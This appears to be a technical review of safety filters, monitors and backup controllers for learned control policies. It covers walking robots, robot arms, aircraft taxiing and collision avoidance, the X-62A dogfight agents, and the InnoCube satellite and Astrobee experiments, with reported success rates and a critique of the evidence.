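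### When the policy gets control back in an unfamiliar state

A policy that learns by imitation is trained only on the states its demonstrators passed through. A filter or backup controller may push the robot well outside those states, and the policy can then fail at the task even after the danger has passed. Changing footstep targets should cause less of this trouble, since the walking policy has learned to follow many different targets.

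Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured the effect on a robot arm. They used two *vision-language-action models*, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and in every run an obstacle blocked the direct path. A safety filter with a control barrier function kept the gripper away from the obstacle.

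Each model trained on 200 demonstrations per task, 50 of which were ordinary direct movements. Depending on the model, the other 150 were more direct movements, varied paths with nothing in the way, or paths over or around an obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the arm finished the task, whether or not it hit the obstacle.

| Extra demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
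|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Ordinary | On | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths | On | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Around obstacles | On | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in no run with it. But with the filter, the π0.5 model finished only one run in 20 on each task. The GR00T model's completion rate fell less, and on the sponge task it did not fall at all, so the size of the drop depends on the policy.

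The demonstrations with varied paths contained no blocking obstacles, but they helped almost as much as those with avoidance paths. The benefit also carried over between tasks. When π0.5 trained on avoidance paths for the sponge and only ordinary movements for the drawer, it closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% when it trained only on ordinary movements.

Huang and colleagues prove that extra demonstrations bring the training data closer to the states the filtered robot will meet, if the extra demonstrations are closer to those states than the ordinary ones. Engineers cannot check this condition in advance, because the states depend on the policy, the filter and the surroundings. Another remedy is a filter that only brakes along the policy's planned path, which keeps the robot in familiar states. But this filter can't steer the arm around an obstacle, so in these tests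 the arm would have stopped in front of it.

### Training with the filter switched on

A policy can also train in simulation with the filter running, so that it learns from the states the robot reaches after the filter intervenes.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in which one Go2 must reach a line and another must stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. The filter looks for the command closest to the policy's own that a learned safety network accepts. If it finds none, it uses a learned backup. They then trained the game policy with this filter and used the same filter in the matches.

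For comparison, they trained four other policies without the filter, using standard ways of discouraging unsafe behaviour, and later added the same filter to each. These are the results of the simulated attack and defence game:

| How the policy learned to be safe | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter added | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training game ends at a violation | 68% | 46% | 70% | 69% |
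| Fixed penalty for violations | 51% | 42% | 69% | 77% |
| Limit on average violations | 22% | 31% | 47% | 71% |
| Penalty that adjusts itself | 63% | 50% | 68% | 76% |
| Trained with the filter | – | 78% | – | 88% |

Adding a filter afterwards made three of the four policies win less often, and one of those three became no safer. In a symmetrical version of the game, where both robots attack, the added filter improved safety in all four cases but changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe commands, so the filter kept interrupting them. They say their own policy learned to avoid unnecessary overrides, but they do not report how often the filter intervened.

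A real Go2 also played the game against a person, ten times in each role. As attacker, the robot reached the line in seven games and broke no rules in eight. As defender, it held out in seven and broke no rules in nine. With the best policy trained without the filter, the robot reached the line in five games and broke no rules in six as attacker, and held out in six and broke no rules in eight as defender. That policy also ran without any filter in these games, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training with one.

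Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, isolated that effect in simulation. In a standard test in which a car drives in circles inside a narrow zone, the policy trained through their learned filter scored 19.2 and broke no rules. Without training through the filter, the same method scored 9.0 and stayed safe in 98.4% of runs.

Their filter is a single network that corrects the policy's command in one pass. When every available command is unsafe, it chooses roughly the one with the least predicted harm. They trained it on a simulated G1 that had to stay out of an area representing a person. While walking, the robot stayed out in 99.95% of runs, compared with 80.4% without a filter, and kept 97% of its task score. It also learned to fall away from that area when it could not stay upright after a strong push.

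They also pushed a real G1 beside boxes that represented a person. It recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong push. These demonstrations were qualitative, with no statistics on safety or harm.

### Depending on the filter

A policy trained with a filter may come to rely on it, as happened in Phan and colleagues' balancing task when policies learned only from corrected commands. If the filter then failed or received bad sensor data, the robot would be left with a policy that was never trained to be safe on its own.

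Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, tested how much their policy had learned by switching the filter off. Their policy steers a Go2 by sending velocity commands to a separate walking policy. The filter's backup is not learned and simply brings the robot to a stop. At each step, the filter predicts the stopping path and checks the robot's distance from 120 laser-scan points at 20 moments along it, which gives 2,400 future safety margins. It combines them with a few other margins into one number, using a smooth version of the minimum:

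−(1/κ) · log Σ e^(−κc)

where the sum runs over the margins *c*, and κ sets how closely the result follows the true minimum. The result is never larger than the smallest margin, so if it is positive, every margin is positive. It can be smaller by up to log(n)/κ for *n* margins, which keeps the robot slightly further from obstacles than necessary. With a single condition to satisfy, the filter can calculate its correction directly. One step took 2.5 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, compared with 30.5 for an optimisation with all the conditions.

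In simulation on the five maps used for training, the policy reached its goal in 99.7% of runs with the filter and 95.1% without it. The remaining runs all failed through a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall. The policy had learned much of the safe behaviour but still needed the filter to prevent some failures. Another policy was trained with a simpler filter that checked only the robot's present distance from obstacles, and its success rate dropped from 90.1% to 76.6% without that filter.

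On the real Go2, Cinun and Hu ran 30 trials with the filter on in each of two new obstacle layouts. The robot succeeded in 22 (73.3%) and 23 (76.7%) of them, compared with 63.3% and 16.7% for the best competing methods. These rates don't separate collisions from other kinds of failure.

One way to reduce dependence on the filter is to penalise the policy whenever the filter corrects it. Cinun and Hu trained one policy with this penalty and one without, then tested both on new simulated maps with the filter on. Runs that neither succeeded nor failed ran out of time.

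| Difference from the training maps | Success, with penalty | Success, without | Failures, with penalty | Failures, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 98.8% | 95.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Medium | 88.6% | 94.4% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| Large | 61.4% | 76.2% | 38.6% | 20.6% |

The policy without the penalty failed less often on all three maps, though it sometimes ran out of time. A low intervention rate is therefore a questionable training goal for a robot that will enter new places, where it may need more interventions.

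How the policy learned from each correction mattered more. In Cinun and Hu's method, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in the policy's command would change the corrected command. When they replaced this calculation with the assumption that the filter passes every change straight through, success on the most unfamiliar map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%.

A policy trained on demonstrations may rely on its filter more than one that practised with the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched off the filter for the sponge task, the arm avoided a collision in 80% of runs after training on varied paths with no obstacles in the way, and in 65% after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. Training on paths around obstacles did not make the policy safe without the filter.

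A policy trained with a filter also adapts to that filter. If engineers later widen the filter's margins or replace its sensors, the filter will correct the policy in ways that did not occur during training, and the engineers may need to retrain the policy.

### The guarantee that is lost

SOTER relies on a backup controller that has been proved safe, and the Black-Box Simplex architecture relies on a monitor that checks each escape path against a model. If both the monitor and the backup are learned, neither can be used to verify the other. The monitor may approve a state from which the backup cannot recover, and the backup may fail in a state where it succeeded in training.

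Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues offer proofs only for a *perfect filter*, which always returns a safe command and never changes a command that is already safe. Such a filter leaves any safe policy unchanged, so training with it rules out no good safe policy. The learned filters only approximate a perfect filter. In the symmetrical game, Wu and colleagues' robot broke a rule in one game out of ten with its filter on, and Zhang and colleagues state that their result is not a guarantee for the controller they trained.

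Cinun and Hu keep a hand-written backup and a filter with an explicit formula, so they can prove more. But their proof assumes a simplified robot that has only a position and a heading on flat ground, and a filter that acts continuously. The real robot walks on legs and gets a new command ten times a second, and it failed in about a quarter of the hardware runs.

Learned components can also share mistakes. If the policy, the backup and the monitor all train in a simulator whose floor has too much grip, then on a slippery floor the policy will run too fast, the backup will take longer to stop the robot than it did in simulation, and the monitor will detect neither problem. Sha argued for a simple backup on the assumption that the two programs fail independently, which is less likely when both train in the same simulator.

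Without a proof, the evidence for safety is a count of test runs, and its strength depends on the number of runs and how closely they resembled real use. Zhang and colleagues' 99.95% safety rate corresponds to about two unsafe runs in 4,096 simulated runs. Wu and colleagues reported nine safe games out of ten as defender, which is compatible with a true safety rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

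## Neural networks flying full-size aircraft with a monitor and a safety pilot

Engineers testing learned policies on full-size aircraft have used a conventional monitor and backup controller, unlike many teams working on walking robots. A safety pilot on board can also disconnect the policy at any time. Two American programmes work this way. In one, Boeing and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace had a neural network guide an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, and later had another network plan routes around other aircraft in flight. In the other, learned agents flew the X-62A, a US Air Force F-16 modified for experiments, in mock dogfights. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, paid for at least part of both.

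### A standard for unproved aircraft software

Developers of aircraft software have to show that a program does what its requirements describe and nothing else. With ordinary code, they trace each part to a requirement and test until they have run all of it. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains that this fails for neural networks because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Complete coverage also proves little, since a few tests can run all of a network's code.

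The taxiing project therefore followed F3269, a run-time assurance standard from ASTM International. The first version dates from 2017, and the revised one is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard describes a primary controller, a monitor, a switch and one or more backups, though it uses different names for them. It adds an *input manager*, which checks sensor data for consistency before the monitor uses them.

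The standard defines where such a system protects the aircraft. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the sets of operating conditions in which each backup can keep the aircraft safe, and M₁, M₂ and so on the sets in which each monitor can detect trouble. The covered conditions are

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

At least one monitor and at least one backup must work. Suppose a taxiing aircraft has one monitor that uses satellite navigation and another that looks for the painted centre line, with the brakes as its only backup. A stretch with worn paint and no satellite signal is outside the covered set, however good the brakes are, because neither monitor works there. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, write in *ASTM F3269* that engineers must then add a monitor or a backup, or forbid the aircraft to operate there. They add that the safety components need the same level of assurance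 that the unproved function would have needed on its own. A network that steers a passenger aircraft would therefore need a monitor built to the strictest rules.

The ASTM standard F3269 defines two boundaries. A backup takes over when the aircraft crosses the inner one, and the safety system has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer one. The monitor may return control once the primary controller's behaviour is acceptable again. ASTM recommends but does not require that designers prevent chattering (rapid switching between controllers) and specify an acceptable false-alarm rate, which they choose themselves.

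### Steering along a taxiway

In the taxiing demonstration, a neural network estimated the position of the centre line from camera images, and the steering followed that estimate. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) gives two safety requirements, that the aircraft must stay on the pavement and that it must not stop on the runway more than necessary. The second matters because braking to a halt, the simplest backup, can be dangerous if another aircraft is about to land.

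Three conventional monitors estimated the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line without using the network:

| Monitor | Method | When the system relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Adds up the measured velocity over time | Normally |
| Conventional computer vision | Finds the painted line from edges and patterns | When satellite navigation was missing or less accurate |
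| Inertial sensors | Adds up measured accelerations | When neither of the others was available |

Adding up measurements also adds up their errors. A constant sideways velocity error of 5 cm/s becomes a position error of 3 m after a minute. The position error from a constant acceleration error grows with the square of the time, so 0.01 m/s² becomes half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute. Inertial sensors could therefore cover only a short gap. To limit these errors, the system reset the satellite estimate whenever the vision monitor had a good view of the line, and started the inertial estimate from the best value available.

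The system always used the monitor with the highest confidence, and then gave one of three commands: normal speed, slow or halt. It chose based on the aircraft's current distance from the centre line and where the aircraft would stop if it braked immediately. For example, an aircraft travelling at 10 m/s and pointing 5° away from the centre line needs 25 m to stop if it brakes at 2 m/s², and drifts about 2.2 m sideways. At half the speed, it needs about 6 m and drifts about half a metre.

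Slowing down therefore gives the system more time before it has to stop the aircraft. In that time, the network may get a better view of the line and the monitor's uncertainty may shrink. Cofer's team tried to avoid needless stops this way.

A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data. According to Cofer, it allowed the aircraft to recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. It thus helped decide when the network could resume at normal speed, while the distance estimates determined the interventions.

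Cofer's team used formal specifications to generate the programs that chose the monitor and the speed order, together with proofs that the programs were correct. The proofs do not cover bad sensor data. Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. On this taxiway they could, mostly because satellite navigation already measured the distance that the network was estimating. The network therefore adds little while satellite navigation works. Where it doesn't work, the main independent check is computer vision, which depends on the same painted line as the network and possibly the same camera.

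### Networks with deliberate defects

To test the monitors, Cofer's team used poorly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 16:00, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. With the monitors on, the system slowed or stopped the aircraft before it left the safe area.

Cofer does not say whether these runs took place in a simulator or on a real aircraft. The team published videos but no counts of correct, missed or needless switches, so no published measurement shows whether the three-level system met its design goal of fewer stops on the runway. Comparing it with a simple halt on the same runs would have provided one.

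A test with a deliberate defect is useful because it checks the sensors, the monitor's calculation, the switch and the brakes together. The defect was realistic, since gaps in the training data are a common cause of failure, but it was an easy one for these monitors. Satellite navigation works equally well in the morning and the afternoon, so the change of light that degraded the network's performance did not affect the best monitor. A harder test would have combined a bad network with missing satellite data and faded paint.

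If a monitor catches all 20 defects injected in a test, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Even that figure assumes that the 20 defects are a random sample of those that would occur in service, but engineers usually pick defects they have already thought of. Tests with a bad network also don't measure how often the monitor intervenes unnecessarily. Measuring that would require long runs with a good network.

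### Planning a route around another aircraft

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the collision-avoidance project needed a backup that could also fly a route. The project's primary controller was a Boeing network that Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary trained for about three years of simulated flying time (*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, 2023). The network had to steer around one other aircraft at the same altitude and return to the original route.

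The neural network was trained on a simplified flat model with tighter limits than the real aircraft, a single-engine Cessna 208 Caravan. For example, the model could turn at no more than 3° per second, while the Cessna could turn at 5°, so a manoeuvre that was possible in the model should also be possible in the air.

Connecting the network directly to the flight controls caused oscillations because the model did not match the aircraft. The researchers instead ran the network on the model and recorded the path as 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, which took less than 60 milliseconds. The aircraft's existing autopilot then flew to each waypoint and corrected the errors. This also made the network easier to monitor, because another program could examine the whole route before the aircraft flew any of it, which was not possible with the steering commands from the race car's policy.

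In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the conflict and returned to its route 98% of the time. In the other 2%, it could not return while keeping a safe distance, usually because the other aircraft had started too close. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the network should not fly without a safety layer. They demonstrated the system on the real Cessna near Moses Lake, Washington, in 2021, but left the flight data for a separate publication.

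Collins built the monitor for this network. Cofer's 2023 slides show how it compared two plans:

1. An alerting system receives the other aircraft's broadcast position and warns of a possible conflict.
2. The network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route.
3. The monitor predicts the other aircraft's path, and its own aircraft's path along each of the two routes.
4. It assesses whether each route keeps the required separation, and a selector sends one of them to the aircraft.

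This monitor checks the backup's plan as well as the network's, unlike the race car's monitor. Cofer does not say how the selector chooses when neither plan keeps the required separation. That could happen if the alert came late, as it did in most of the 2% of cases that failed, and a second planner would then be little help.

Both plans also depend on the same prediction, in which Osipychev and colleagues assumed that the other aircraft would neither change its intentions nor react. Their route covers 400 seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 60 m/s travels 24 km. If it turned by 10° at the start, it would end up about 4 km from its predicted position. The monitor would need to repeat the assessment during the flight, and Cofer's tests included replanning to extend the period the assessment covered.

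The other tests used various directions of approach, a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network. Cofer does not say which tests the team flew and which it simulated. As with taxiing, he does not report how often the selector chose correctly, chose the backup needlessly or missed a bad plan.

Cofer also reports a mathematical analysis of Boeing's network with a tool called Marabou, which can examine a whole range of inputs instead of a sample. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. It also showed that the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. This fault was not planted, and a test with a deliberately bad network would not have revealed it, although a monitor that compared predicted separations might have caught it in flight.

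### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A, a modified F-16, can imitate the handling of other aircraft, so it was useful for testing unproved flight controls long before learned agents flew it. Its experimental system is limited to a smaller range of speeds, angles and loads than the F-16 can handle, which leaves a pilot room to recover. If the aircraft leaves that smaller range, a *safety trip* disconnects the experiment and gives the pilot the ordinary F-16 controls.

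In December 2022, a joint military team that included the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) ran 12 flight tests with AI agents, some of them learned. The team skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft and went straight to a full-size jet. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed the agents in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (DARPA, 2023).

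Mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in 2023. According to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the team began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved to nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, a pilot had just over a second, which is hardly enough to notice a mistake and correct it. A safety pilot therefore has to act on a trend, or on a limit that both crews agreed in advance.

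Kohler reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software, or about 5,000 lines per flight. The team could change so much because the safety trips stayed the same. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the trips protected the aircraft very well and that the team left them alone. He said that every test had counted as "low risk", no riskier than normal F-16 flying. ASTM's F3269 likewise aims to let developers update the unproved function without repeating much of the approval process.

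The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes later flights in which an agent practised evading missiles, again with test pilots aboard who could disengage it. The jet is also due to receive a radar called PhantomStrike, which should let testers see whether agents can pick out possible threats.

### Which limits engineers thought necessary

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, worked out in detail what such a flight would need. They analysed a hypothetical test called Have Leash, in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation behind a crewed leader. The wingman would be either the X-62A or a Learjet with a similar experimental system. They list these examples of quantities that could cause a trip:

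- the positions of the elevator, ailerons and rudder, and how fast they move;
- the angles at which the air meets the aircraft, from below and from the side;
- the load on the aircraft, vertically and sideways;
- airspeed, roll angle, roll rate and yaw angle;
- the speed of the horizontal tail and the limits of the structure.

None of these trips monitors the other aircraft, so an agent could fly smoothly into its leader without setting one off. Hobbs and colleagues therefore put a safety filter between the policy and the trips, using control barrier functions to keep the aircraft a safe distance from its leader and inside the test area. The safety pilot is a third layer, responsible for everything else.

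The filter would not enforce several rules, which were left to the pilot's judgement because a short violation might be harmless. Within 500 feet of the leader, for instance, the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail, and the wingman should fly lower so that its pilot can see the leader. It should also avoid the leader's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engine. The policy would learn these rules in training.

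The layers can also interfere with each other. If the filter avoids the leader by turning too hard, it may cause a trip, and the pilot then takes over mid-manoeuvre, close to another jet. Hobbs and colleagues require the filter to stay within the limits of the aircraft and the pilot. They don't specify how much extra margin it needs to keep trips from ending tests too often, and they leave the acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms to the design stage.

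They did not report any flights, so their list shows what careful engineers expected to need, not which limits the agents in the dogfights reached. The accounts of the dogfights by Kohler and DARPA mention only that the pilots could take over, so it is also unclear whether the agents flew with a filter.

### How often anyone disconnected the agent

Kohler writes that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. He does not say how often the automatic trips disconnected the agent, or whether the pilots took over in other tests. After a May 2024 flight with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall on board, the Air Force said the flight controls had "remained untouched", FlightGlobal reports.

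The number of monitor trips appears to be unpublished. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that officials withheld even the agents' win/loss ratio, citing national security. A fight can end early without a trip or a takeover. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* mentions strict "knock-it-off" criteria, such as a minimum altitude. In air combat training, a knock-it-off call means everyone must stop fighting. A flight could include several such calls and still count as one in which no pilot used the safety switch.

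Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights without a takeover, the real takeover rate could still be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence, so they would provide little evidence about rare failures. That calculation assumes the agent stayed the same, but the team was changing thousands of lines of code between flights. Every large change makes the earlier flights weaker evidence about the new version.

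### What a quiet programme leaves untested

When an agent never reaches a limit, the team learns that it behaved well in those tests but learns much less about the safety layers, because a monitor that never trips could be working well or broken. The pilots did practise some handovers. In the procedure that Hobbs and colleagues describe, an engineer switches the policy off after each test point and the safety pilot resumes control. These handovers are planned and happen in steady flight, whereas a trip would come without warning, perhaps in a hard turn.

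Hobbs and colleagues suggest testing the filter separately by having a scripted controller fly the wingman towards the leader or the edge of the test area, so that the filter has to stop it. The leader could at first be a computer simulation or a simulator on the ground, which would remove the risk of a real collision. The scripted controller serves the same purpose in flight as the defective taxiing network, and it also lets engineers repeat the same approach at different speeds and measure the remaining distance.

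Engineers can test for needless interventions by having the safety system only record what it would have done. Have Raider, an earlier formation-flight programme on the same aircraft, used an automatic air-collision system this way while the safety pilot protected the aircraft. The recordings would let engineers compare every alarm with the pilot's judgement. NASA's team also used this kind of test in the first 61 of its drone flights.

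The human backup also limits how far the results carry over to uncrewed aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the safety pilot as the usual "catch-all" backup in tests of autonomous aircraft, and a pilot can respond to situations that no list of trips anticipates. An uncrewed aircraft would not have that protection, and a remote operator might see the problem late or lose the radio link.

Uncrewed combat aircraft have no safety pilot on board, so companies that want to fly them with learned agents are building automatic replacements. Shield AI (2025) describes a monitor that sits between its agent and the flight-control software and intervenes if the aircraft is about to hit the ground or another aircraft. In June 2025, the company flew a version for avoiding ground collisions on a small Cessna 170, which is much slower than the jets the monitor is meant for. Ordinary F-16s have carried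 a system with a similar purpose for years.

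## Learned controllers given scheduled minutes of control in orbit

In two space experiments in 2025, operators decided beforehand when a learned policy would take control, what it would do and how many minutes it would have. A monitor could end the policy's control early, but unlike the aircraft tests, these experiments had no safety pilot who could do so at any moment. One policy turned a small German satellite called InnoCube, and the other flew a robot called Astrobee inside the International Space Station. The satellite's monitor never acted, and the robot's monitor acted once.

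### Turning a satellite

InnoCube weighs 4.2 kg and has orbited about 520 km up since January 2025. It turns using three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite turns slowly in the other. Its standard controller sets the torque on each wheel from the pointing error and the turning rate. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeLaR* how a neural network took over this job for a few minutes at a time. They trained it by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation. Once a second, the network reads 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the turning rate and the wheel speeds, and outputs a torque for each wheel.

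The first window was on 30 October 2025, during a ground station pass that lasted from 11:40 to 11:49 a.m. local time, according to the University of Würzburg. Operators still had to send every command live, during passes of at most 12 minutes. The satellite was turning at about 3° per second and had to rotate almost 150° to reach its target. It came within 1° of the target on every axis after 114 seconds and stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of the published record. Later, the satellite could run stored commands in sequence while out of contact, and operators limited each experiment to 15 minutes for safety and to save power.

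Djebko and colleagues describe no test that the satellite had to pass before the policy took over. The policy started from whatever attitude and turning rate the satellite had. In training, they varied the starting rate by up to 5° per second on each axis. On 13 December the satellite was rolling at 6.2° per second, slightly outside that range, when the window opened, and the policy still settled it in 58 seconds. Later manoeuvres in a window began with the satellite almost still. For these, operators reset the software's record of where the satellite was pointing, which has the same effect as ordering a new turn.

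### What would have ended the window

A monitor called the Safety Cage runs alongside the control software and compares the satellite's measurements with limits that operators can change by radio. In the December tests, the main limits were:

- 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) for two of the wheels and 700 for the third, which turns the satellite about its long axis;
- a change in wheel speed of 100 rpm per second;
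- a turning rate of 20° per second on any axis;
- 15 minutes in total.

The software clipped the policy's commands to the wheel limits, like a crude safety filter. If the satellite had exceeded a limit anyway, the Safety Cage would have switched the policy off and left the satellite idle, with no commands to its actuators, even though the standard controller was on board. The wheels would have shut down some time later. The takeover would have been latched, meaning that an operator would have had to reset the system before another experiment. Idling is safe for InnoCube because it has solar panels on every long side and gathers enough power even while tumbling.

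The main danger was a fast spin, which could strain the antenna rods and weaken the radio link. The limit on wheel speed does much of the work here. If the satellite starts at rest with its wheels stopped, its turning rate about an axis is

ω_satellite = (J_wheel / J_satellite) · ω_wheel

where *J* is the moment of inertia, or resistance to turning. With the published values, a wheel at 1,500 rpm turns the satellite end over end at about 12° per second. At the wheel's top speed of 16,400 rpm, the rate would be 130° per second. About the long axis, where the satellite is much easier to turn, even 700 rpm gives 24° per second, so there the limit on the turning rate matters too. The policy would need nearly six seconds of full permitted torque to reach 20° per second, and the software runs once a second, so the monitor would have several chances to notice.

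The limits on wheel speed also protect the satellite after a takeover. When a spinning wheel stops, its momentum passes to the satellite, which Djebko and colleagues list as one way a fast spin could start. Without the limits, shutting down the wheels could cause the spin that the monitor was meant to prevent.

The Safety Cage did not intervene in any experiment, partly because of how the policy was trained. The version that flew in October had been trained with no limit on turning rate and might have exceeded 20° per second on a long turn. Before the December tests, the team trained it for another billion simulated steps, with the limits in place and a penalty for turning faster than 10° per second.

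### Accuracy against the standard controller

The team ran the same two lists of manoeuvres with each controller. A manoeuvre counted as settled once the error on every axis stayed below 1° for at least 15 seconds.

| List of turns | Learned policy settled | Time to settle | Standard controller settled | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, repeated | 7 of 7 | 44–96 s | 3 of 7 | 66–74 s |
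| Varied turns | 6 of 6 | 52–124 s | 2 of 6 | 78–134 s |

The standard controller settled on every turn only when the team relaxed the tolerance to 1.8° for the first list and 2° for the second. But engineers had tuned it by hand for a mission whose strictest requirement was 17°, and nobody retuned it for these tests. Djebko and colleagues call its results a reference rather than a direct comparison, and note that its commands were smoother than the policy's.

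Both controllers relied on gyroscopes alone to track the satellite's attitude. A gyroscope error of 0.01° per second adds up to 1.2° over the two minutes between manoeuvres. The table therefore shows how well each controller followed the satellite's own estimate of its attitude, which may differ from its true attitude.

In simulation, the policy settled the repeated turn in 14 to 38 seconds. The real wheels responded less reliably than the simulated ones, and after starting up, a wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds. On 8 December, one wheel twice failed to respond for several seconds, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle. A wheel's measured speed could also jump when its real speed had not changed. One jump, on 15 December, was about 185 rpm, more than a quarter of that wheel's 700 rpm limit. If the wheel had been spinning near its limit, the faulty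 reading might have caused a false intervention.

### A robot that failed to dock

Astrobee is a cube about 30 cm wide that flies around the space station's cabin on electric fans. On 27 May 2025, a policy from the US Naval Research Laboratory flew it for about seven minutes. *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space* (Winget, 2025) reports that three scientists prepared the experiment in three months. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the flight.

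The robot was docked when the window began. The team had already tried the policy in NASA's simulator and on a ground copy of the robot that floats on air over a granite table. The policy replaced only the software that calculates the force and torque the robot needs. The software that estimates the robot's position and drives the fans stayed the same.

The robot backed half a metre out of its dock, turned 20° one way and 20° the other, moved another half metre and lined up to dock again. During the docking attempt, its position error exceeded the threshold the team had set for the policy, and the software automatically switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then decided to return control to the policy for a second attempt. The robot lined up again and docked, this time while the radio link was down. Nobody on the ground could have stopped it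 then, so the automatic switch was the main protection left.

The Debrief's *US Navy Scientists Teach Zero-Gravity Robot to Fly in Space*, based on a statement from the laboratory, describes a five-minute flight without human help. Chapin and colleagues' own account is more reliable. They report a seven-minute flight in which an operator started the second docking.

Chapin and colleagues could not determine why the first docking failed, but suspect that the station's movement led to a wrong estimate of the robot's position. The standard controller uses the same estimate. If it was wrong, the monitor may have reacted to an error that did not exist, and the standard controller would have taken over with the same bad information. In that situation, holding still is safer than flying on towards the dock. They do not report the threshold, the robot's speed or how far it drifted before the standard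 controller steadied it.

The policy was less accurate than the standard controller, though for the flight the team could compare it only with a simulation of the standard controller undocking. The robot met Astrobee's usual criteria, which are an error of at most 0.1 m and 20° according to *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025). The 20° limit is loose for the turns in this flight. If the same tolerance applied, a robot that ignored an order to turn by 20° would have been exactly at the limit.

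Before the flight, the policy reached its goal in 92% of simulated runs. If each of the eight manoeuvres had that chance of success, at least one would fail in about half of flights. The simulated goals were more varied than the real ones, so the true odds may have been better. The policy was attractive because it tolerated changes in mass. It still succeeded in 89% of runs when the robot's simulated mass varied by up to 9 kg, its full mass, while the standard controller oscillated in a simulation that removed 7 kg.

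### Drones standing in for spacecraft

Neither orbital experiment used a filter that looked ahead for a collision, but a separate group that included the US Air Force Research Laboratory had tested one on the ground. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) flew a quadrotor in a caged room to simulate a spacecraft flying around another to inspect it. In the main runs, 1 m in the room represented 65 m in space, and 1 second represented 10 seconds.

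The policy had learned the task without any safety rules. A filter based on control barrier functions corrected its commands to enforce these limits:

- The spacecraft must be able to brake before its centre comes within 10 m of the other's.
- It must stay within 1,000 m.
- Its speed must not exceed 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre of distance.
- Its speed along any one axis must not exceed 1 m/s.

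On a direct approach, the third limit is almost always the strictest. At 20 m, it allows 0.24 m/s, while the braking rule alone would allow about 1.25 m/s. The braking rule is stricter only in the last 30 cm or so.

Dunlap and colleagues flew the same policy with and without the filter. Without it, the spacecraft flew a nearly circular orbit and saw almost all of the 99 inspection points within 350 seconds, then kept circling to find the last few. With the filter, it orbited slightly closer and missed some points, but saved fuel equivalent to a 10 m/s change in speed. Dunlap and colleagues write that the filter intervened "frequently" to enforce the speed limits, but don't report how many times or for what share of the flight.

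In those runs, the filter used the simulated spacecraft's exact position, and the drone only copied the path. The team then repeated three experiments using the drone's measured position instead. In one, the primary controller was designed to steer towards a collision. The filter had held the simulated spacecraft 10 m from the other's centre when it used exact positions, but the spacecraft crossed that limit when it used measured ones. This counts as a collision because the model treats each spacecraft as a sphere with a radius of 5 m. The filter then kept the spacecraft close to the limit, whereas the primary controller would have driven it on to the other's centre.

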